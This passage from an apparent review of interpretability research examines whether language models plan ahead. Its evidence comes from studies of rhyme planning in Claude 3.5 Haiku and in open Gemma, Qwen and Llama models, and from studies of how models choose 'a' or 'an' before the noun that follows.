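The researchers checked the graph by intervening in Haiku itself. They suppressed a feature by forcing its activation to a negative multiple of its normal value, and injected one by switching it on where it had been inactive. In the first set of tests, they kept the text unchanged, changed features at the newline, and measured the probability of each possible last word. Suppressing or replacing the features for the planned words and the rhyme sounds strongly affected these probabilities.

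Keeping the text fixed matters because the newline state also produces "His", the first word of the second line. If Haiku were free to rewrite the line, a change at the newline could alter that word, and the rest of the line might follow from it without any later position reading the plan. With "His hunger was like a starving" fixed, a change at the newline can reach the last word only through attention.

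The researchers next suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time, using the "green" feature they had found in a different poem. This affected the last word only when done at the newline.

This isn't surprising for "rabbit" and "habit", since those features were active only on the newline and there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. The result for "green" is more informative, because injecting that feature closer to the end of the line did not make Haiku write "green". The feature therefore doesn't seem to simply make the model produce the word next. It apparently has to be present at the position from which later positions read the planned ending.

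The method may exaggerate how sharp this result is. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed at their original values during interventions. If the last position originally attended only weakly to "hunger", a word injected there was unlikely to affect the last position, even if it would have done so with the attention weights free to change. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also points out that the test of positions used a single poem and that the original study doesn't give a number for the steering strength.

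The researchers then let Haiku rewrite the whole second line, drawing 500 samples per intervention to estimate how often each ending occurred. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a new line that ended in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The injected word evidently influenced the ending more than the sound of "grab it", which was still in the text.

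### Twenty-five other poems

To see whether this worked beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If every poem received both words, as the published examples suggest, that is about 35 of 50 lines.

One poem began with a silver moon casting "its gentle light". Without an injection, Haiku ended the second line with "peaceful night". Injecting "green" made it write "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" made it write that the moon lit the path of "a lone white rabbit". In another published example, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

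The 70% figure measures how often Haiku can use a planned word that the researchers inserted at the newline, not how often it plans one unaided. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder had no feature for the planned word in the other half, or Haiku sometimes doesn't plan, and the researchers can't tell which from this study.

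Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that Haiku had a plan of its own, because it removes a representation that was already active. In the previous section, swapping states rarely changed the story animals. Here, the representation on the newline helps cause the later word, so this is forward planning.

### How "rabbit" leads to "like"

To test for backward planning, the researchers built a second graph for "like", the fourth word of the line. In this graph, the same "rabbit" features on the newline feed into a group of comparison features. These are normally active just before phrases such as "like a", and here they promote "like".

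When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku changed this part of the line to suit "habit". The change makes sense because hunger can be called a habit directly, but a line about hunger that ends in "rabbit" almost needs a comparison. So the planned ending affected a word three places before it.

The effect on "like" makes it unlikely that, for this couplet, Haiku stored "rabbit" at the newline, left it unused for six words, and retrieved it only at the end. The results for the last word alone don't rule that out. The effect doesn't show that every word in the line depends on the plan. "His", for example, could begin many second lines, including ones that end in "habit".

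### "Habit" as an unchosen alternative

Haiku never wrote "habit" in the original couplet, but a feature for that word was active before the line began. "Habit" was a candidate for a word seven tokens ahead, and its feature was at a depth that later positions could read. Haiku always took the most probable token, so the network's computation, rather than a random draw, determined the choice of "rabbit" over "habit".

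Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "appears to use the activation of multiple features to represent alternative plans", and that it holds these in parallel. The evidence for "habit" is thinner than the evidence for "rabbit". The "habit" feature was present in the graph, and the line ended in "habit" when the "rabbit" feature was suppressed, as one would expect if the model already held "habit" as its second choice.

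However, with "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku might have worked out "habit" as the next-best rhyme while writing the line, without using the "habit" feature stored at the newline. English has few common rhymes for "grab it", and the first line was still available to every later position. If Haiku relied on the stored feature, suppressing it along with "rabbit" should make "habit" a much less likely ending than suppressing "rabbit" alone.

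A graph can also leave out alternatives because of how researchers build it. They trace back from the word the model wrote and remove features that contributed little to that word. A third candidate could have been active on the newline but been removed because it had almost no influence on "rabbit". The graph also excludes features that other features had switched off entirely, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. "Rabbit" and "habit" may therefore be only some of the candidates. An activation also isn't a probability, so we can't tell from the two features how close Haiku came to choosing "habit".

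### A second method on the same couplet

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied the couplet again with a method that needs no transcoder. They trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. They could then edit the description, rebuild the state, and see whether the model behaved differently.

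They took the description of the newline state and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". When they replaced Haiku's newline state with one rebuilt from the edited description, at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan, Haiku consistently wrote "mouse". This is useful support because it doesn't depend on the 30 million features or researchers' labels for them. But it comes from the same company and tests the same couplet, and a state rebuilt from text that repeatedly mentions mice might promote "mouse" whether or not the original state contained a plan.

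The results were less clear in the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Descriptions of its newline state also mentioned a "rabbit" ending, and adding the difference between the edited and original versions to that state changed the rhyme about half the time. When it did, "mouse" and "house" were the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the state outright, the method used on Haiku, had no effect. The researchers suggest that the plan in Opus may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

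The descriptions of Opus's state also contain "habit", in phrases such as "For that is the habit of a rabbit". This is weak evidence for a second candidate, because the tool's descriptions often contain made-up details. In this example, they mentioned lines of verse that weren't in the prompt.

### What the graph leaves out

For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms to the substitute so that its activations and outputs match Haiku's exactly, but the two may still reach the output in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict how switching off one feature affects another, and found a correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way, the two differed more with each layer. The effects of interventions on Haiku's actual output are therefore more convincing than the details of any path in the graph.

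Fixing the attention weights is a more serious limitation for questions about reading earlier states, because the graph can't explain how the model, at "starving", located the plan on the newline. In a simple example from *Circuit Tracing*, a model reads a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later completes "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, in which the model finds that name because "Aunt" came before it.

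Lindsey and colleagues also chose the couplet from among their successes, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Jacopin (2026) stresses in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku or repeat the experiment on it because the model is closed. They have to look for the same mechanism in open models, where the results so far are mixed.

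### Asking Haiku about "like"

Suppose a user asks Haiku, after the couplet is finished, "Why did you write 'like' in the second line?" The newline and "was" would be especially relevant earlier positions. The newline has the features for "rabbit" and "habit", and "was", the position that produced "like", presumably has the comparison features. Both sets of features influenced later computation in the original run, and their traces below the final block would still be in the cache. A model that read those traces could answer that it planned to end the line with "rabbit" and needed a comparison to lead up to it.

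Haiku could also reconstruct that answer from the finished couplet, because "like" introduces the rabbit, "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it", and it is common knowledge that poets often choose the rhyme first. Asking which other ending was possible is hardly better, because "habit" is an obvious rhyme.

Haiku's use of the plan while writing also doesn't show that it would retrieve the plan when asked about it, because the positions that process a question have different attention queries from "was" and "starving". In the same study's addition example, Haiku describes a method other than the one its graph shows, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

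An experimenter could test whether Haiku recalls its plan or reconstructs it from the text by injecting "green" at the newline, keeping the original couplet as prefill, and asking which endings the model had considered. Nothing in the visible text suggests "green" as a rhyme, so if Haiku named it more often after the injection, the altered state must have influenced the answer. The experimenter would also need to ask unrelated questions, to check whether the injection simply made Haiku more likely to mention "green" on any subject. Lindsey and colleagues report no such test, so their study gives strong evidence that Haiku used the plan to write the couplet, but no evidence that it could report the plan afterwards.

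## Planned rhymes in Gemma, Qwen and Llama

Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama are families of models whose weights anyone can download. Three 2026 studies looked for planned rhymes in these models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues find implicit planning in all 23 models they tested, the smallest of which has 1 billion parameters. Ma and Rui find that only one of their 14 models, Gemma-3-27B, relies on a rhyme held at the newline. Hanna and Ameisen find that Qwen3 models plan a rhyme in advance but do little to prepare the rest of the line for it.

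The studies' measurements agree more than their conclusions. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the second is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." A model could hold information about the rhyme at "fright", at the newline, or at both. That information could be the sound the second line has to end with or the word "night" itself. Much of the disagreement comes from which position each study counts and from treating information about the sound as a plan for a specific word.

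### Probes find the rhyme at the newline

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had each open model write new ones by always taking the most probable token. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the resulting couplets to predict the model's rhyme word from a single hidden state, and tested the probes on the other 200.

The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline on average. At that distance, the same kind of probe found nothing in ordinary text. In the rhyming text, probes on the last word of the first line and on the newline predicted the rhyme word well. Probes on the words of the second line did much worse, although those words are closer to the rhyme. The information seems to stay at the end of the first line instead of moving forward through the second.

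The difference between the newline and the first token of the second line grows with model size. In Gemma-3 it rises from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 it is indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest models. By this measure, larger models in all three families hold more information at the newline about the rhyme.

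Ma and Rui point out a less interesting explanation. If the newline attends strongly to "fright", its state will contain information about "fright" whether or not anything reads it later. A probe can then learn from the training couplets that a line ending in "fright" tends to be followed by one ending in "night".

### Replacing the newline state

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui took five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the "fear" version, copied a hidden state from it into the "fright" version, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". Each model wrote 20 lines per pair. In one successful case, the second line was "and hoped that someone would appear."

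The prompts already included the opening words of the second line (here, "and hoped that"), so a patch at the newline could affect the rhyme only through attention.

The table shows how often the line took the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the states at one position in all layers at once.

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
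| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten other models, replacing the newline gave the new rhyme in 0% to 7% of lines. So in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme is present at the newline, in layers that later positions can read, but it has almost no effect on the line's ending. These models get the rhyme from the last word instead.

Size alone doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B is the exception, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. Tokenization alone doesn't explain it either. Gemma's tokenizer gives the newline its own token, while Qwen's and Llama's merge it with the comma before it, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also use separate tokens and show no effect. Ma and Rui leave the cause open.

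Jacopin ran a similar test on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. When Jacopin replaced one poem's newline states with the other's at every layer, the fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the test was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. The two poems' newline states did differ, so the newline in this model also encodes something about the preceding word that the rhyme doesn't depend on.

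### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time shows where influence shifts from "fright" to the newline. In the early layers, replacing the state at "fright" is highly effective and replacing the newline state has no effect. Around layer 30, the effect of replacing "fright" drops sharply and the effect of replacing the newline rises, peaking at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. The 95% interval for the peak is wide (48% to 78%) because the five pairs varied from 40% to 90%. Patching the comma between the two positions had almost no effect at any layer.

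The model has 62 blocks. By the reading rule, later positions read the newline's state after block 33 in the attention step of block 34, so 62 − 33 = 29 blocks can use it. That is nearly half the network, so the model has more than enough blocks to turn the rhyme into a choice of words. In long conversations, fewer blocks can read the newline, because only one block in six of Gemma 3 can attend to tokens more than 1,024 positions back. If a question came later than that, only five of those 29 blocks could read the newline from it.

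The rule also helps explain why patching "fright" stops working. Changing its state after block 33 affects only what block 34 and later blocks read from that position. If earlier blocks have already copied the rhyme to the newline, and the second line reads it from there, the change comes too late to affect the second line's rhyme.

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that do the copying. Replacing the output of any single head at the newline had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the newline attends to the last word. Three of them put 95% to 99% of their attention on it. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads with those from the "fear" run did almost nothing, but replacing the top five (three in layer 28 and two in layer 30) gave the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

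This test leaves the route uncertain, because a head's output in the "fear" run could reflect differences at the comma or the newline as well as at the last word. Two-stage path patching isolates the route:

1. Run the "fright" prompt with only the state at the last word replaced by the one from "fear", and record what each of the five heads writes at the newline.
2. Run the original "fright" prompt again with nothing changed except those five outputs, which take their recorded values.

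Any change in the rhyme must now have passed from the last word through these heads to the newline, and from there to the second line. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when Ma and Rui replaced the whole newline state at the best layer, so these heads reproduced about 90% of that effect. Using random sets of heads or heads that attend to the comma had no effect, and neither did replacing the outputs of feed-forward steps at the newline. The 90% is a rough estimate from only five pairs, and its confidence interval extends past 100%.

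### Does the model normally read the newline?

Patching shows that a rhyme inserted at the newline can control the line. It doesn't prove that the model ordinarily relies on its own copy there, which Ma and Rui list as an open question. Maar and colleagues provide some evidence on this from the same model, Gemma-3-27B, by blocking attention to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme properly when both were blocked. It still rhymed well when either one was available, although the words before the rhyme set it up best when both were.

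So the newline copy is useful but not essential. A model that can't read it can still get the sound directly from "fright" when it writes the second line. This also suggests why replacing the newline never works every time. The original word is still in the cache, and some information about it can bypass the patched position, as Maar and colleagues suggest for their own newline experiments.

"Handoff" therefore describes well where a late change has an effect, but it doesn't mean that the last word becomes irrelevant. The same redundancy matters for recall, because a correct answer about the rhyme could draw on the state at the newline, the state at "fright" or the visible word itself.

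### Steering in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "king" or with "light", and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. To steer a new poem from one family to another, they took the difference between the two families' average hidden states, scaled it, and added it at one position in the poem. For each model they reported the layer and position that worked best.

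In most models, steered lines rhymed with the new family about as often as unsteered lines rhymed with the original one. Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui also repeated their experiment with steering vectors, though they didn't test Gemma 2. In their tests, steering the newline in Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40, but had no measurable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

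Successful steering at the last word alone can't distinguish planning from improvisation. Adding the vector at "brick" may just make the hidden state there resemble that of a word like "pain", and the model would then rhyme with "pain" as if the user had typed it. A model that didn't select a rhyme until the final word of the second line would respond the same way. Maar and colleagues did rule out the trivial possibility that the vector only swaps one shared final token for another, since most of their rhyming words are single tokens with only the sound in common.

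The size of the intervention also varies between models, even with the same multiplier of 1.5, because the steering vectors differ in length. When Jacopin computed vectors of this kind, the one for Gemma 2 2B was about ten times as long as the one for Llama 3.2 3B. This makes comparisons of steering strength between model families less reliable than the finding that steering works.

### Regenerating the last word

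To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took a second line that the model had written to rhyme with "brick", such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted "trick" and the whole first line, then had the model complete what was left. If the model had built the line to lead up to the rhyme, words like "trick" should be likely even without a first line to rhyme with.

In all 23 models, the regenerated word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other nine families appeared. When a line had been written under steering toward a new family, the regenerated word belonged to that family about as often as it belonged to the original family in ordinary lines.

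This is better evidence of planning than the rhyme itself, but the subject of the poem could produce some of it. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, so the second line may be too, and a line about darkness can easily end in "light" without planning. Steering reduces this problem because it changes the rhyme family without changing the first line. It may not eliminate the problem, since a vector averaged over lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" probably encodes some of those words' meaning as well as their sound.

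### Two heads in Gemma 2 9B

Maar and colleagues also traced how Gemma 2 9B uses the rhyme while writing the second line. They steered the newline at layer 27 and looked for places in the middle of the line where this changed the next word. For example, after "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally continues with "every trick", but when steered towards rhymes with "pain", it preferred "sun and rain".

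Two heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, account for most of this change. They attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, and they do so from every position in the second line. The researchers removed the steering but gave these two heads the outputs they had produced under it. They then measured the model's score for "sun" minus its score for "every":

| Condition | Score for "sun" minus score for "every" |
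|---|---|
| No steering | −2.60 |
| Only the two heads' outputs replaced | 4.61 |
| Steering at the newline | 5.48 |

Steering raised the difference by 8.08, and the two heads alone raised it by 7.21, or 89% as much. The affected word, "sun", comes two words before the rhyme, "rain". In the three other couplets examined, the two heads alone produced 59%, 66% and 93% of the steering effect. In all four, the rhyme at the end of one line affected a word that comes before the rhyme in the next. The couplets were chosen for their large changes, so they can't show how often the model works this way.

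These two heads in Gemma 2 9B read the end of the first line from positions in the second, whereas the five in Gemma-3-27B copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline. In Gemma 2 9B, feed-forward steps in layers 30 to 39 then turn what the two heads read into specific words. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they make a significant difference at only a few positions, mostly towards the end of the second line.

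A single feature provides further evidence for the newline's role in this model. It responds to words that rhyme with "night" and is also active on the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A comparable feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to newlines in this way, which fits the failure of newline steering in Llama.

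### Qwen3 fetches the sound late

Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs to study Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 985 first lines written by Qwen3-32B. They found a fairly clear mechanism in the larger models. These models start the second line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, features that respond to the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it picks up features for the rhyme's sound. If the first line ends in "stayed", the features for that sound then remain active in the second line until the model writes "laid".

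Interventions support this account. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the near-end-of-line features early in the second line, most models rhymed more than two tokens sooner than normal. When they strongly suppressed the same features, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly before. To steer the rhyme, they suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The table gives approximate results for the larger models.

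| Type of rhyme | Normal accuracy | Accuracy for the new rhyme when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60% | 40% |
| Assonant (only the vowel matches) | 80% | up to 60% |

The steered figures look modest, but the models didn't rhyme reliably to begin with. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning. Steering changed the middle of the line in the 8B and 14B models, and by more than random sampling would. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, then had the model finish each while still steering it. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from both lines, so the changed wording was no better suited to the new ending.

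The 14B model seems to plan a few words ahead in rare cases. A few of its graphs contained a feature for a specific word before the model wrote it. For example, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in the middle of ordinary children's stories, the model sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording to it, and smaller models did worse.

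### How "universal" and "only Gemma-3-27B" can both be true

| Study | Position that counts | Models where changing it moved the rhyme | Preparation in the words before the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | last word or newline, whichever works better | all 23 | some in every model |
| Ma and Rui | newline | Gemma-3-27B, out of 14 | not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen | end of the first line | mainly Qwen3 8B and 14B | little |

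Maar and colleagues count a plan at the last word as planning, while Ma and Rui look for a plan that has moved to a later position. Their measurements are compatible. Ma and Rui's patches at the last word worked 59% of the time in Llama-3 1B and 37% in Gemma-3 1B, so by Maar and colleagues' standard, Ma and Rui would also have found planning in models of about 1 billion parameters. By Ma and Rui's standard, Maar and colleagues' newline results would have shown planning in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B.

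The meaning of "planning site" also shifted within one paper. Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* originally reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had an equivalent of Anthropic's planning site. A July 2026 correction explains that the intervention worked at the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, and did nothing at the newline. One would expect an effect at that last token from a model that improvises.

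The disagreement about backward planning is more substantial, because Maar and colleagues found some in Qwen3 as well. Their regeneration test removes the first line and all steering, so only the remaining words can favour the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place and keep steering while the model picks the last word. If the steering is strong enough to decide that word whatever comes before it, a slightly better-prepared line would make no visible difference. Hanna and Ameisen's test could therefore miss weak preparation, while the regeneration test could count a shared subject as preparation. Qwen3 models probably adjust their lines a little towards a rhyme, but seldom build a line around it.

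### A rhyme sound and a chosen word

Most of these experiments concern the sound of the rhyme. The visible text has already fixed that sound, so the model doesn't choose it. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the second has to end in a word like "night", "light" or "sight", and the model can work this out from "fright" at any later position. If forward planning requires an earlier state to represent the later word, representing its sound isn't enough.

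The choice of "night" over "light" is different, since the first line allows both. Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, and suppressing one changed which word it wrote. Finding something similar in an open model would require holding the sound constant and varying the word. Ma and Rui's probes predict the exact word, but Ma and Rui did not test whether the probes can tell "night" from "light" after first lines with the same sound, and their patches always change the sound.

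Maar and colleagues also tried to steer between two words in the same rhyme family. They collected first lines that led a model to end the couplet with "night" at least 80% of the time, and others that did the same for "light". From the hidden states at the newline, they computed a steering vector. They then applied it to a first line ending in "tight", which rhymes with both, and sampled the second line 500 times to estimate each probability. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, a weaker effect than for whole rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

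Even the result for Gemma-3-27B is hard to interpret, because only a handful of first lines passed the 80% filter and the subject of each strongly suggested its ending. A vector made from these lines could steer the second line towards the subject of night, making the word "night" more likely even if the model had no plan to end on it.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B the first line of Claude's carrot couplet, and the model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Their test for planning looks for a feature that promotes a specific later word. Suppressing the feature must also change the next word, change something in between and remove the later word from the line. No feature met these conditions at any point before "habit". The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at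 the final step, where they combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". This is evidence against an early choice of "habit" in this model, but the model could still have stored the rhyming sound earlier, because the test only detects plans for a specific word.

The hidden state at the newline depends only on the text up to that point, so it is the same in all 500 random samples from one prompt. If some samples end in "light" and others in "night", that state cannot have determined which word would appear. At most it made both likely, and the outcome depended on the words sampled after the newline. When the line ends in "night", the state could still hold "light" as an unchosen alternative.

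## Choosing “a” or “an” before the noun

To choose between "a" and "an", a writer has to know how the next word begins. A language model writes the article first, so it can choose reliably only if it already has some information about the next word. This plan is much shorter than one for a rhyme, but it usually concerns a specific word rather than a sound that many words share.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The first sentence shows the model what kind of continuation to write. Qwen-3 14B continues with "an", and the obvious word to follow is "accountant". The model produces the article from its state at the final "is". If that state represents "accountant", and this representation helps produce "an", the model is planning backward by one word.

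### Small models know the noun but write "a"

The test set had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an". Every model got "a" right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy on "an" depended heavily on model size, as did the number of active features for the coming noun.

| Qwen-3 model | Result when "an" is correct | Noun features active at "is" in those cases |
|---|---|---|
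| 0.6B and 1.7B | always "a" | very few |
| 4B and 8B | sometimes "an", more often in the larger model | many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14B | "an" more than 80% of the time | many in both cases |

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the small models usually wrote the intended noun, so vocabulary isn't the problem. These models apparently identify the noun too late to affect the article, and default to "a", which is far more common in English. GPT-2 Large, a much older model, has the same bias. The blog post *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* reports a test on about 10 million tokens of text, in which "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

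### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs for these prompts and found a chain of features at "is". Features for "accountant" activate others that promote the word or its first letters, and these activate features that promote the correct article. Hanna and Ameisen also searched automatically for features that were active at "is" and either promoted the expected noun or responded strongly to texts containing it. Like the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these features represent the word in general and aren't specific to planning.

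The researchers then changed the noun features. Where a model had been right, they set these features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. Where it had been wrong, they multiplied them by five, and the probability rose sharply. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

Multiplying a feature by five does nothing if the feature is inactive. The method also worked on the 4B and 8B models, so they must already have represented the noun in at least some of their failures, but too weakly to overcome the preference for "a". Hanna and Ameisen call such mechanisms nascent. Weak links from the noun to the article could also contribute to the failures, but the researchers only counted features and didn't test the links.

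Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". The model needs the noun mainly to override its default.

### Ruling out a simple overlap

An "accountant" feature could promote "an" without any step that determines which article the noun needs. The vector that the feature adds to the hidden state could happen to point partly in the same direction as the output vector for "an". If something else in the model promotes both articles, that overlap would be enough to make "an" more likely than "a".

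To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features again while holding all other features at their original values, so that the change could affect the output only directly. Zeroing the noun features now did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. So most of the original effect must pass through later features, probably including those that promote a particular article.

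They also amplified the noun features in the middle of ordinary children's stories. The models often then wrote the noun, but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This is further evidence against a direct overlap and shows that the features can help cause the noun itself as well as the article.

The direct-effect test also helps show whether later positions can read a feature. A feature that acts through features in later blocks can't be in the final block, so by the reading rule, later positions can read the state that contains it. Hanna and Ameisen don't give the features' layers, so their results don't show how many blocks would be left to use the information.

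### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Hanna and Ameisen use a second task to address the possibility that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, so that choosing the article is just the first step in writing it. In this task, a model completes "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there". The verb has to agree with a number that the model hasn't written yet, and "is 1" isn't a stock phrase.

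The pattern was similar for "is" and "are". All the models could produce "are". The smallest failed on "is", the 4B model scored just below chance, and models from 8B upwards were perfect. The graphs often contained a feature for "1" that activated features promoting "is". Zeroing or amplifying such features changed the verb as expected, but only when "is" was correct. Features for larger numbers were less common, either because the model doesn't have them or the transcoders missed them.

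The Spanish version, with "el" and "la", worked less well. No model chose "la" in more than about 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the noun features had little effect. Few of these features were active, and some that were active responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3's Spanish is too weak.

A test in Chinese, a language Qwen handles well, gave better results. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. The researchers used ten sentences and replaced the features for one noun with those for another. The rate at which this produced the new noun's measure word ranged from about 20% to 52% and generally rose with model size. Direct effects accounted for around half of this, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their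 nouns.

### Steering the answer from the end of the question

Maar and colleagues looked for the plan at an earlier position. They paired nouns that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggested one or the other. They used these questions to steer each model from one noun towards the other near the end of a new question. The prompt then continued with a line break and "Answer:", so the change could affect the article only if later positions read it through attention.

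In all 23 models, steering shifted both the noun and the article before it in the expected direction. Steering worked best at the question mark in some models, including the Llama and Qwen models on questions that either noun could answer. In most other cases, it worked best at the last word of the question. The best layer was always in the middle of the network, although the search left out the lowest and highest layers.

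When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other noun produced it far less often than questions that suggested that other noun did. Steering worked better on neutral questions, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Maar and colleagues suggest that the plan for an answer is spread over several positions, so changing one position isn't enough.

As with steering the last word of a line of verse, the vector might just make the question resemble one about whales. The model could then work out both "a" and "whale" at the colon after "Answer", without having stored a chosen noun at the question mark. The experiment shows that later positions use information from the end of the question to choose the article, but it is weaker evidence that the model had already chosen an answer at the question mark.

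The noun might also have changed only because the article did, since "elephant" is unlikely after "a". Maar and colleagues checked a similar possibility in Gemma-3-27B with questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Steering the question mark towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers to this question and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone can't explain the wrong number.

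This example was unusually successful. On average, steering changed 3 to 1 in 9% of answers. Steering in the other direction changed "is" to "are" 53% of the time but never changed the number to 3, so the vector can evidently affect the verb without changing the planned answer.

### Layers that represent the noun

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* gives the layer measurements that Hanna and Ameisen leave out, though for other models. It decodes the coming noun from the state that produces the article, using only cases where the model's top predictions matched both the article and the noun in the text. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the correct noun was among the decoder's top five candidates about 90% of the time in the best late layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was 82% at the final layer, compared with 45% when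 decoding ahead from random points in the text. In French and Italian models, tested on similar choices ("le" or "la" versus "l'", and "un" versus "uno"), the forecast was already accurate in the middle layers.

The same study then steered the state along a direction meant to represent the opening sound of the forecast noun. This reversed 84% to 90% of article choices in the three smaller models, but only in late layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, it reversed 86% at layer 78 of 80, where later positions would have two blocks left to use the state.

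It is less clear that this direction represents the noun. By the late layers, the state also represents the article the model is about to write. A decoder trained to predict the noun can learn that words after "an" start with a vowel sound, so the direction may partly represent "an". In the French and Italian models, steering worked at the output of the final layer, where no blocks remain, so a change there can only alter the articles' scores directly. Hanna and Ameisen's direct-effect test was designed to rule out this overlap between noun and article. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that the noun influences the article, though the decoder is better evidence about where the noun is present.

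*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* traces a single example in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks. The prompt first describes climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then continues with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gives "an" a probability of 64%. Patching suggests that information about "apple" reaches the last word in block 27, which leaves nine blocks in which later positions can use it. A single neuron in block 32 then promotes "an". With "apple" replaced by "lemon", restoring only that neuron's original value recovered half of the lost preference for "an" over "a".

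### Recalling the noun or inferring it

Suppose Qwen-3 14B finishes its sentence with "an accountant" and a user asks why it wrote "an". The correct answer is that "accountant" begins with a vowel sound. The model could give this same answer by reading the state at "is", where the noun helped cause the article, or by applying a rule of grammar to the visible text.

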